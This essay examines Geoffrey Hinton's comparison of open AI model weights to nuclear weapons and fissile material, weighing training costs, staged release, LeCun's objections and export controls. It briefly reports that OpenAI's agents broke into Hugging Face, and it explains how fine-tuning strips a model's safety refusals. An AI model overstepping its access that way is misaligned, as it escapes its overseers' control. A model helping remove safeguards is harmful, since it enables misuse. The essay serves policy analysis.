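# Comparing the release of AI model weights to handing out nuclear weapons

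## What Hinton said, and what releasing a model's weights means

On 9 February 2024, at a conference in Toronto, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that open-sourcing big AI models is "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack". Radio Shack is a chain of electronics shops where North American hobbyists bought cables and spare parts. The Vector Institute, a Canadian centre for AI research, hosted him. Hinton helped to found modern AI, and his work on neural networks, the technique behind today's chatbots, earned him a share of the 2018 Turing Award and of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

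Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024), in *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, reported the reason Hinton gave for the remark: "Bad actors can then fine-tune them for all sorts of bad things." They also reported that he thought slowing AI down was no longer feasible because the economic incentive to speed it up had grown too large, which was why he had not signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. He asked instead for a "huge effort" to keep the technology from bad actors and to train AI to be more benevolent, and he urged regulators to stop companies from open-sourcing large language models. The remark was therefore part of an argument that governments can still try to control who holds powerful models, even if nobody can slow their development.

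The Toronto remark compares a model to a finished weapon, bought in a shop and ready to use. Hinton later made a different claim, comparing a model's weights to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. A good answer to one comparison may not address the other at all.

### The exchange with LeCun

Hinton had compared releasing weights to handing out finished bombs before, as a joke. In autumn 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a co-winner of the same Turing Award, asked on X whether open source could have stopped Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. According to Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*, Hinton answered: "Let’s open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." He added that it should all be fine, since the good guys "will always have bigger ones than the bad guys". LeCun replied that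 AI is meant to make humanity smarter, not to wipe out cities, and wrote, "I fail to see how this analogy has any relevance."

One of the two claims Hinton was mocking is that openness makes a technology safer. This is a reasonable claim about ordinary software, because many programmers read the code, and when one of them finds a hole, someone writes a fix and everyone installs it. In *AI #179 Part 2*, published in summer 2026 under the name thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this reasoning fits truly open software but mostly fails for AI models whose developers publish only the weights. He seems right about repairs, since nobody can read through billions of numbers to find the ones to fix, and a user who liked the fault can keep the old version even if the developer publishes a safer one. He is less clearly right about finding faults, because outside researchers who have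 a model's weights can run safety and security studies that a closed service would not permit.

The other claim is that the good side will always have the stronger version. With nuclear weapons, a larger arsenal does not shield a city from one small bomb. It only threatens retaliation, which would not deter some attackers. Whether the same is true of AI probably depends on the attack. A defender with the better model may find and patch holes in a bank's software before an attacker with a weaker model gets to them, but a population can't be protected as quickly against a new virus. LeCun's reply on X addressed neither claim. He rejected the comparison, arguing that the two technologies serve different purposes, and has since developed that into a longer argument.

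### What a developer hands over

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights are the numbers that the network multiplies by. They start out random. During training, a program shows the network a piece of text, has it predict the next word, and compares the prediction with the actual next word. It then adjusts every weight slightly to make the right word more likely. After trillions of words, the weights hold what the model has learned. In an interview for the Nobel Prize's website, published as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton said that people write the program that tells the network how to learn, but the finished system has "extracted its structure from the data", and nobody programmed that part.

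Training a large model is expensive, and the result is a file of weights. The largest version of Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model and change it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send in text and get text back, and the developer can log what they ask, refuse some requests or close an account. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. It specifies that the developer of an open model need not publish the training code or data, and may attach conditions on use.

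Releasing only a model's weights falls well short of making it fully open source. Open-source software comes with its source code, the instructions programmers write and can read, under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and share it. A fully open AI model would come with its weights, its training code and a good account of its data, but few models come with all three.

Hinton was therefore using "open-sourcing" loosely, and the press account was even less precise. Balakrishnan and McIntyre paraphrased him as wanting regulators to close off the "source code" of large language models. Source code alone would not help a bad actor much, since the actor would still have to gather the data and pay for the training run. The danger Hinton named was fine-tuning, which starts from weights. In the Nobel interview, recorded on 6 December 2024, he mentioned weights directly: "People are now releasing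 weights of large models, which I think is crazy." He had just said that he expected using AI to design viruses like Covid to become relatively easy soon, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". Making the same argument as in Toronto, but without the nuclear comparison, he said that released weights make this easier still, because such a person can take a large model and fine-tune it.

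### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind, starting from the finished weights and using a small set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand legal questions with good answers to make it better at handling such questions. This costs a small fraction of what the original training did, because the model can already write grammatically, recall facts and follow an argument.

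Developers use similar methods to make a model refuse dangerous requests. These refusals are stored in the weights, so someone who has the file can remove them by training the model further on examples in which it complies. Kapoor and colleagues list this among the consequences of open release, though they point out that some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service (OpenAI did for GPT-3.5 by January 2024) and face a similar problem. A closed developer can at least inspect the examples that customers submit.

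Removing a model's refusals has also become easier since Hinton spoke. According to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), it used to take time and deep expertise but became far more accessible and popular within a few months, while open-weight models came to trail closed ones only slightly. Hinton's reason therefore looks stronger now than it did in 2024 with regard to who can do the fine-tuning, but it doesn't establish how bad the "bad things" are. Removing refusals gives a user access to what the model already knows and can do, so the harm depends on the model's abilities and on how much of the same help people could find elsewhere.

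### Five properties of an open model

Kapoor and colleagues name five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. These properties help test Hinton's Radio Shack comparison, because only some of them fit a shop that sells nuclear weapons.

*Broader access.* Nearly anyone can get the weights. A developer may try to restrict downloads, but such limits are hard to enforce, as Meta found in March 2023 with the original LLaMA, which it had meant for approved researchers. This matches the shop in Hinton's comparison, which sells to customers without asking questions. Kapoor and colleagues add that practical barriers can remain, especially expertise and the price of computing. Unlike a finished bomb, a model needs further equipment, and the full 140-gigabyte Llama 2 is much too big for the graphics card in a gaming computer.

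Anyone who has a model's weights can customise it by fine-tuning it or shrinking it. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits. At four bits per weight, Llama 2 shrinks to about 35 gigabytes, which fits on two good gaming cards. Pruning deletes weights that contribute little. Running a model can therefore take less hardware than it first seems. But customisation also accounts for much of what is good about open models, such as versions that work better in languages the original developer neglected. Nuclear weapons offer no comparable benefit.

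Once a model's weights are released, people can run it on their own machines without sending anything to the developer. This lets a hospital use the model on patient records without passing them to an outside company, but it also means the developer can't see when someone uses the model to plan a crime.

A developer cannot rescind access to weights it has released. It can ask hosting sites to take the file down, which stops some further downloads, but people who already have copies can keep sharing them. The comparison to a shop selling nuclear bombs understates this problem. A shop sells each bomb once, and the police might trace the buyer and seize it, whereas a file can be copied for free and every copy works as well as the first. In summer 2026, two members of the US House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that would require large AI companies to be able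 to shut their models down in a crisis. As thezvi notes, an open-weight model cannot have such a switch, and the bill leaves those models out.

By default, the developer of an open model does not see how people use it. But some users run open models through commercial hosting platforms, which know what models they are serving and could work with the developer to catch abuse. This isn't possible when someone runs a copy on their own computer.

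Kapoor and colleagues derive the benefits of open release from the same five properties, and do not offer the list as a case against it. The benefits include more competition, wider scientific access and less power for a few companies to decide what a model may output. They propose a separate test for the dangers, marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already allow.

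### Others who make the comparison

Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, also drew a nuclear comparison at the World AI Cannes Festival in February 2024. His institute had published the pause letter that Hinton declined to sign. Brakel argued that humanity has already decided to handle certain technologies with care, and gave human cloning and "open source nuclear research" as examples. Wodecki (2024) reported the panel in *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* one day before Hinton spoke in Toronto. Brakel compared AI to published nuclear knowledge rather than to a finished bomb or its scarce ingredient. His comparison is easier to accept, because someone can agree that some research should stay secret without thinking that an AI model resembles a nuclear weapon.

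Brakel's fellow panellists answered as if he had compared AI to the warhead itself. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, said that nuclear weapons are one specific application of a wider technology, while AI has many applications. LeCun called the analogy "ridiculous". Brakel replied that he was talking about a probability of disaster, not a certainty.

More recently, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar comparison without mentioning nuclear weapons. He told the Estonian broadcaster ERR in November 2026 that open-weight models could within a year pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he was referring to users who remove the safeguards and make biological weapons, and he said that nobody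 can contain the software after its release. He thought a possible remedy was a security lock that manufacturers build into chips and users cannot remove. Like Hinton, Russell compared the weights to a finished weapon and described the same mechanism, but he put the danger in the near future. Hinton's 2024 sentence was in the present tense, which is harder to defend for the models of that year.

### Hinton's nuclear images in 2026

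In autumn 2026 Hinton again drew on nuclear history, this time on its accidents. *AI教父辛顿：今明年AI领域有可能发生切尔诺贝利等级的事故* (2026), published on 4 November by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, covers an interview he gave to the Guardian. That summer, OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hinton likened the break-in to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, as a warning that fell short of catastrophe. He thought that an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl could come in 2026 or 2027. He mentioned Chernobyl again later in November in a conversation with Channel 4 News, described in Kennedy's *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026).

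The Chernobyl comparison suits companies that lose control of models they have kept to themselves, because a reactor accident happens to an operator who was supposed to be in control. The example Hinton gave the Guardian also fits his earlier worry about released weights. He described hackers using AI to black out a region for a long time or paralyse the financial system for a week, and hackers can use downloaded models. There is no public sign that he has taken back the Radio Shack remark.

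His policy position has changed more visibly. In 2024 he proposed a ban on open release as a substitute for slowing AI down, but Kennedy now puts him firmly among those who want to slow it down, and fast. Hinton's own phrasing is milder. He told the *Atlantic* in September 2026 that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He also called for independent government evaluators to test models. In October he joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*).

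He has also argued that developers should have to prove a frontier model safe before release, as drug companies must with a new medicine. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 summarised that proposal, from an interview of 6 October, in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). Such a rule would cover both open and closed models, but it would matter more for open ones, because a regulator who approves a closed model by mistake can still order the developer to switch it off.

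## The case for: weights as the scarce ingredient of a bomb

Hinton's stronger comparison is between model weights and fissile material, rather than a finished bomb. He argued in January 2025 that small states lack atomic bombs because fissile material is so hard to make. Large AI models are similarly hard to produce, costing perhaps $100 million to $1 billion to train. Releasing the weights removes the main constraint on bad actors, who could never have paid for the training themselves. He seems to have made this argument in Theories of Everything's *Why the Godfather of AI Now Fears His Creation (ft. Geoffrey Hinton)* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Curt Jaimungal.

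The nuclear half of the comparison is historically accurate. Physicists in many countries know roughly how a bomb works. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and only a small share on designing the weapon.

Hinton had been moving towards this version for some months. In an August 2024 keynote, he objected that criminals "grab those weights and fine-tune it" (Buntz, 2024, *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*). Buntz added that training can cost over $100 million, far more than most cybercrime groups could spend.

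The comparison with fissile material also largely avoids a weakness that Hinton sees in the comparison with bombs. In a February 2025 podcast interview, Tech Stuff's *The Story*, he said that atomic bombs are good only for destruction, whereas most uses of AI are very good. LeCun had made much the same point to him on X. Uranium, however, also fuels power stations, and governments still guard its enrichment.

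### The argument step by step

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training a highly capable model costs more than nearly all would-be attackers can pay.
2. Once someone has trained the model, other people can run and adapt it cheaply.
3. Some models can help people cause mass harm.
4. A developer cannot undo a release.
5. Therefore, a developer that releases the weights of such a model gives away the thing that held attackers back.

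Every large model costs far more to train than to adapt, and no developer can recall weights once people have copied them. But models differ in whether they are capable of helping to cause mass harm, and in whether an attacker could afford to train one like them. For example, releasing a model that can only write poems would endanger nobody, even if it cost a billion dollars to train.

The conclusion also assumes that attackers were stopped mainly by the lack of a capable model. If they lack a laboratory, or could get the same help from a textbook, free weights change little. There is less to argue about with fissile material, because any weapons-grade uranium can go into a bomb. Weights vary more in how much they would help an attacker, so the comparison can hold for some releases but not others.

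### What training costs

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) made an early scholarly case for holding some models back and estimated the cost of training Llama 2. Meta reported that the 70-billion-weight version took about 1.72 million hours on the A100, a graphics processor (GPU) built for data centres. At $1 to $2 an hour, that comes to $1.7 million to $3.4 million. The whole family, including smaller versions, took about 3.3 million hours, or about $6 million at an early-2024 price of $1.80 an hour. These sums leave out salaries and data.

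A successful ransomware gang could find $3 million, so Llama 2 is a poor example of a model that only the rich can make. Hinton had much larger models in mind. Seger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the computing for a frontier model cost $10 million to $100 million, and cited a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years. Hinton's range for early 2025 falls between the two. Companies rarely publish what a frontier training run costs, so the projection is at best a rough guide for 2026.

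Using a finished model is far cheaper than training one. Two A100s have enough memory to hold the largest Llama 2, and in 2023 anyone could rent the pair for about $4 an hour, or roughly $2,900 for a month of continuous use. Training the model on the same two chips would have taken 98 years. Seger and colleagues thought a graduate-level course in machine learning would be enough to fine-tune a model, though experience helps when something goes wrong. Teaching a model a dangerous ability it lacks is harder, because the attacker needs suitable data. Once people have the weights, safeguards offer little protection because fine-tuning can remove them.

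The gap between training and use therefore seems real and very large, but it is less certain that the training cost will keep attackers out for long. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-3, the most powerful language model of mid-2020, cost at least $4.6 million to train, and that by September 2022 a developer could in theory have matched it for $450,000. If costs kept falling at that pace, someone could match a $100 million model for about $1 million four and a half years later. Keeping weights closed would then give defenders a few years to prepare, which may still be worth a lot, but it would not keep attackers out permanently.

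Some dangerous models may not have been expensive to train. Seger and colleagues mention ordinary drug-industry tools that researchers showed could help design chemical weapons. These tools are narrow and well behind frontier models in general ability. An argument based on the cost of training barely applies to them, though their release may call for just as much care.

### Which models are too dangerous to release

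Seger and colleagues argued that some future models would be too risky to release, "at least initially", and that developers should prepare for the possibility that the next generation would qualify. They did not claim that the models of 2023 were already too risky. They had in mind models that perform a wide range of mental tasks as well as people or better, and harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They avoided the term "frontier model" because a model doesn't become less dangerous when newer ones overtake it. A rule that lets developers release any model that is a year or two old could therefore allow the release of dangerous ones.

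A clearer example of such an ability than any available in 2023 came in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) cites the case and asks whether society would be safer if open models gave everyone such skills. The question deserves some attention because the company itself releases open-weight models. Mythos is a closed model, so the case supports the premise that some models can do great harm but doesn't show that any released model has done so.

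Defenders can use the same skills. To judge which side gains more from a release, Seger and colleagues borrow a framework from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. They consider whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and can apply it, as well as how many people will look for solutions, whether good ones exist, and how easily they spread. For ordinary software, these factors mostly favour publication, partly because attackers can often find security holes themselves.

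With highly capable AI, they tentatively conclude that attackers gain more than defenders. Researchers don't understand the models well enough to find the source of many faults, and some remedies require changes to society as well as to the model. Attackers also have good reason to refuse a safety update, because it often removes some of the model's abilities. A developer that misjudges this balance can't undo the release, which is why irreversibility matters so much to their case.

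Thinking Machines Lab is less sure which side gains, and calls the uncertainties "genuine". The fissile-material comparison, like the finished-bomb one, leaves out how a strong model can help defenders.

### Release in stages

Seger and colleagues propose several ways to share a model without publishing its weights, at least at first. In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually and watches how people misuse or modify the model before deciding on the next step. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model, and gave research institutions access during the process. A developer can also check people's identities and intended uses before letting them download the weights, and mark each copy to make leaks traceable. For some systems, the public may not need access at all. For example, a trusted operator could run a drug-discovery model that might also design poisons, and the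 public could still get the medicines it helps develop.

This resembles how governments treat nuclear material, which only licensed operators may hold. The drawback is that someone must choose the operators. Seger and colleagues worry that companies would favour researchers who suit their commercial interests, and would steer supposedly independent work by deciding what outsiders may examine. They suggest that an independent body could handle requests. They concede that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors.

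Thinking Machines Lab has since adopted a similar plan. The lab would begin with monitored access and fine-tuning on its own servers, let vetted defenders work with the model, and release the weights only when the evidence supports it. It also has to move through these stages quickly, because lessons about defending against one generation of models may be out of date by the next.

Even some of the people most worried about AI want open release to continue for safer models. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think the race to build AI smarter than humans would probably end in human extinction. When he testified to the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons on 26 November 2025, a member asked what guardrails legislators could set up before harm occurs. According to the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025), he said that a model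 able to help discover new drugs might also help someone create a bioweapon more powerful than any before, and questioned whether such a model should be open. He wanted a framework for knowing who can train the most powerful systems, and warned that spreading them "openly in perpetuity" could make the world unstable. But he said "we should open source all the ones we can" that don't carry those risks.

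Bourgon, like Seger and colleagues, thus restricts the argument to models that are dangerous enough, which makes it much easier to defend than a ban on all open release. But the argument then requires a way to tell which models are that dangerous. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and they call it highly enriched at 20 per cent or above. Nobody has a comparable number for a model. Seger and colleagues name the abilities that worry them, such as helping to make biological weapons or to attack vital infrastructure, and leave the exact standards to later work.

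### Copies, hardware and skill

Weights are worse than uranium in one respect, just as they are worse than finished bombs. They can be copied freely and are never used up, so a single release supplies every future attacker. Theft is also harder to notice than with uranium, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Seger and colleagues expected leaks to be frequent for this reason, so the fissile-material comparison is also relevant to how well companies guard the models they don't release.

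An attacker with the weights still needs other resources. According to Business Insider, LeCun told *Wired* in December 2023 that terrorists would need "2,000 GPUs somewhere that nobody can detect", along with enough money and talent. He said even China lacked the means because of the American embargo on advanced chips.

The number of GPUs an attacker would need seems to matter mainly for training, the step that a release lets the attacker skip. Training the largest Llama 2 from scratch would take about 36 days on 2,000 A100s, but running it takes only two of those chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would need at least 25 chips, or seven after compression to four bits per weight. At the 2023 price of $2 an hour per chip, that is $14 to $50 an hour, and a few rented chips are easy to hide among the many that businesses use. Running thousands of copies at once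 would take a great deal of hardware, but Seger and colleagues point out that a few good answers may be enough if one of them reveals a critical hole in a country's infrastructure.

LeCun's remark about China looks worse now than when he made it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models, and that researchers say this is narrowing its gap with the United States.

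His argument about talent is stronger, and one could add materials to his list. A model may explain how to grow a virus, but someone still has to obtain the ingredients and do the laboratory work, which inexperienced people often get wrong. For a biological attack, the weights may be closer to a good technical adviser than to fissile material. A cyberattack requires no physical ingredients, and a capable model can do much of the skilled work itself, so if the comparison holds anywhere, it is probably for cyberattacks. How much the released models help in practice has to be measured.

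### Too late for the models already out

Hinton conceded in 2025 that it was too late to stop this, because Meta and others had already released the weights of such models. The concession follows from his premise that nobody can undo a release, since a later ban could not undo it either. But the concession applies only to the abilities those models have. A ban could still prevent the release of a later model with more dangerous abilities, and Hinton's argument would apply fully to that model.

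Thinking Machines Lab used similar reasoning before it released its model Inkling in 2026. The lab and four outside organisations tested the model, and the lab also fine-tuned it to bring out its most harmful abilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. If attackers can already download something equally dangerous, another such model gives them nothing scarce. But if many developers apply this test in turn, each may release a model slightly more capable than the last. Each step may look too small to matter, until anyone can download a model that no developer would have released in a single step. Thinking Machines Lab partly guards against this by treating the comparison with existing models as necessary but not sufficient, and by also asking whether a new model makes harmful abilities easier to use.

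## The case against: purpose, generality and control

LeCun objected to the nuclear comparison on X, and again on a Cannes panel in February 2024, arguing that a bomb is built to destroy while AI is built to make people smarter. According to Wodecki's report of the panel, he said that any powerful technology can do good or harm, and that people should ask whether humanity would be better off with or without AI.

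This is a sensible way to judge a whole technology. Few people want to ban cars, even though road accidents kill more than a million people a year. But Hinton wanted to stop companies from releasing weights, not to abolish AI. LeCun therefore has to compare a world with open weights to one with only closed models, and show that open weights have benefits closed models can't provide.

At Cannes, LeCun said that openness lets more people inspect the code and brings in a more diverse community of developers. He also said that the big companies warning governments about existential risk were the ones developing AI in secret. He compared tighter rules to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing, which he said gave the rulers more control and protected vested interests. The charge of self-interest has some force against companies that sell closed models, but it doesn't fit Hinton well, since he had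 left Google the year before. LeCun himself then worked for Meta, which had its own commercial reasons for giving models away.

### LeCun's case for openness

LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025, made the argument about power more fully in a keynote at UN Open Source Week 2026, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He said that people increasingly ask an AI assistant instead of going to a primary source. If a handful of American and Chinese companies supply all the assistants, he argued, those companies will shape what everyone else reads, including about politics. No AI system is unbiased, so people need a choice of assistants for the same reason they need a varied press. Most countries cannot afford to build a good model alone, so in his view that choice depends on open models.

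His remedy is Project Tapestry, in which partners around the world train one model together. Each partner trains on its own data and computers and shares only "parameter vectors", which are lists of weights, not the data. Anyone may then fine-tune the finished model. If the project succeeds, it will deliberately make a frontier model's weights available to everyone.

This seems to be LeCun's best argument. It applies to both versions of the analogy because it concerns the harm restriction does, not the danger of the thing restricted. Nuclear controls never did this kind of harm, since a country that cannot enrich uranium still has its own newspapers.

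He says much less about the dangers themselves. He told the UN audience that fears about cyberattacks and recipes for biological weapons are "very widely overstated", but gave little evidence. He said that language models are smart in only two areas, coding and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. But writing an exploit is coding, and an attacker can check one by running it. Cyberattacks therefore fall within an area where he accepts that models are smart, and they are also where Hinton's comparison is most plausible.

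LeCun has also repeatedly used the printing press as an analogy. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, and he told the VivaTech fair in Paris that this was like banning the press to keep people stupid. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). At the UN he called such limits "medieval obscurantism".

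Printing is a good comparison in some ways, since it had a vast range of uses and nobody could recall a book once copies had spread. But even governments that protect the press have tried to keep some things out of print. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and a judge granted a temporary order. The government dropped the case some months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. Hinton could cite the judge's order, and LeCun could cite the government's failure to keep the information out of print. A model also does more than a book, since it can apply what it has learned to the user's problem and correct the user's mistakes.

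LeCun said clearly in a 2024 interview that he would still insist on open source once AI was powerful enough to affect humanity, as reported in AsianFin's *Meta AI Chief Says Artificial Intelligence is Not a Nuclear Bomb*. In the same period he was saying that large language models would never reach human intelligence and that his own alternative might take a decade. His confidence thus depends partly on a forecast that there will be time to make such systems safe. Someone who expects human-level AI within two or three years has less reason to share that confidence.

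### Weapons and general-purpose technologies

Francesca Rossi said at Cannes that a nuclear weapon is only one application of a wider technology. By that reasoning, a warhead should be compared to something like a finished piece of malware. This is a strong objection to Hinton's Radio Shack remark, which compares a general-purpose model to a bomb.

Rossi's objection is much weaker against Hinton's later comparison, which replaced nuclear weapons with fissile material. Fissile material has peaceful uses too, so Hinton could accept everything Rossi said and still defend that comparison. LeCun's argument from purpose is limited in the same way.

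Horowitz and Kahn (2025) develop the argument from generality further in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Michael Horowitz directs a research centre on world affairs at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn studies security and technology at Georgetown University. They oppose proposals from Sam Altman of OpenAI and others for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They argue that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and that the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb, whereas most uses of AI will be commercial.

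They take seriously the worry that AI could give unskilled people the knowledge to make weapons of mass destruction, though in 2025 they were unsure whether the danger was real or hypothetical. They add that having more physicists with doctorates also makes such weapons easier to acquire, and nobody regulates advanced degrees as weapons. This parallel is weaker than it looks, because a doctorate takes years and trains one person, whose identity the university knows, while anyone can copy a file of weights in an afternoon.

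Restricting a general-purpose technology deprives more people of useful things than restricting a specialized one, but generality doesn't make the harmful uses any less harmful. Governments could impose strict rules on uranium enrichment partly because few people outside the industry noticed them.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain that governments can't restrict only the harmful part of AI, because a model's peaceful uses can't be separated from its harmful ones. By contrast, a country can run nuclear reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that depend on this distinction.

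Klyman and Piliero probably distinguish too sharply between peaceful and military nuclear technology. They say that extracting plutonium has no peaceful purpose, but France does it to make fuel for power stations. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, which is why Iran's programme has been so contentious. Still, inspectors can check how nuclear material is used, while nobody can certify that a set of model weights can be used only for medicine.

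People on both sides can use this argument. If developers can't release a model's helpful uses without its harmful ones, Hinton can conclude that they should withhold dangerous models entirely. LeCun can reply that withholding them also deprives the public of every helpful use that requires the weights. Who is right depends on the size of the harms and benefits, which the analogy can't measure.

### Keeping out states and keeping out criminals

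The most direct scholarly challenge to the fissile-material comparison is about control. Horowitz and Kahn say AI has no excludable input, meaning no ingredient that some actors can keep from others. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others can't get without them, such as plutonium or enriched uranium.

The nearest equivalent they find is computing power. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML, and Nvidia dominates their design. But smugglers have moved large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make comparable ones, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Klyman and Piliero are more hopeful that chips can be controlled, because the United States and China together had more than two-thirds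 of the world's computing power in 2024, and because training a model, like building a bomb, requires a finite physical input.

The scholars are asking what could stop a state or a large company from building its own model, whereas Hinton is asking what stops a criminal who could never pay to train one. China's progress in making chips doesn't directly help a ransomware gang. The gang lacks the finished weights, which a developer can withhold by keeping them on its servers. Horowitz and Kahn mention trained models only briefly, as software that companies have reason to spread widely for profit, but a law could change those incentives.

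Anthropic drew a similar distinction in a July 2026 statement on open-weight models. It was worried about authoritarian governments using powerful AI for war and repression, but it argued that publishing the weights makes no difference to that danger, since the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military. A state that has built its own model doesn't need to download one, so an open release matters much more for the criminals Hinton has in mind than for the states that nonproliferation policy is about.

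However, the scholars' argument becomes relevant to criminals again once several countries can build strong models. If nobody can stop those countries from building them, criminals need only one country to publish its weights. Weights are therefore an excludable input only while every developer with a comparable model keeps its own closed. Horowitz and Kahn make part of this point when they say that open models a little behind the best closed ones may be good enough for most business, military and illicit uses.

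Rivals can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights. They send the model many questions and train their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Selling nuclear power doesn't spread weapons material in this way, because customers can't extract plutonium from electricity.

### All or nothing

Finally, Horowitz and Kahn argue that nuclear weapons have all-or-nothing strategic value, because even the oldest and crudest bomb changes how other states treat the state that has it. They think AI is more like aircraft carriers or engines, whose value rises with their performance. They allow that a future superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead.

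The argument is convincing against the comparison to a finished bomb. Selling someone a bomb gives them the ability to destroy a city, and most model releases make a much smaller difference. The argument is also somewhat convincing against the comparison to a bomb's ingredients. The IAEA treats about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough to make a bomb. A tenth of that is not enough for a bomb, but even a middling model gives a hacker some help.

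But this makes a temporary restriction on weights more useful, at least for cyberattacks. If the outcome depends on how good the attacker's model is compared with the defender's, keeping attackers six months behind helps defenders for as long as the gap lasts. Horowitz and Kahn themselves say that export controls buy time, and that the question is what to do with it. Biological weapons may be different, because a model good enough to guide someone through making a virus stays good enough, however much better the newest models are.

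### Why the analogy may understate the problem

Most of the differences so far make AI look less alarming than nuclear weapons, but one makes it look more alarming. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a capability that anyone can use and improve. No government has ever made a warhead, or the material for one, available to the public.

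Gibbons uses the quotation to compare the head of an AI company who decides to release a model with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Each can make a very consequential decision alone. The harm from releasing a model comes later, when other people use it maliciously. The comparison covers closed models as well as open ones.

Nuclear weapons have never been released to the public, and nobody has had to manage a world in which millions of people keep nuclear material at home. Their history therefore offers little guidance on living with a public release of model weights. Nonproliferation policy has dealt with a few dozen governments that wanted or might have wanted a bomb, and nine countries now have one. Inspectors watch known sites, and customs officers look for heavy equipment such as reactors and centrifuges, which Klyman and Piliero note are relatively easy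 to notice when they cross a border.

Klyman and Piliero therefore look to other precedents, in which states limited their use of a technology they could not contain. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged not to use hacking to steal intellectual property, though each country kept the ability to do so. Agreements like that can restrain governments, which have something to lose by breaking them, but they do little to restrain Hinton's "one crazy person".

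### Export controls and Chinese open weights in 2026

Governments spent much of 2026 learning which parts of the release of model weights they could still control. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

American rules had not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced controls on exports of advanced chips and of the weights of certain closed models. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, the rule excluded models whose weights were public, so a developer could avoid the control by publishing its model's weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

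Governments can restrict closed models more easily than released weights. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. Cody (2026) concludes in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. But the order did make the models unavailable, which it would not have done if people had already downloaded the weights.

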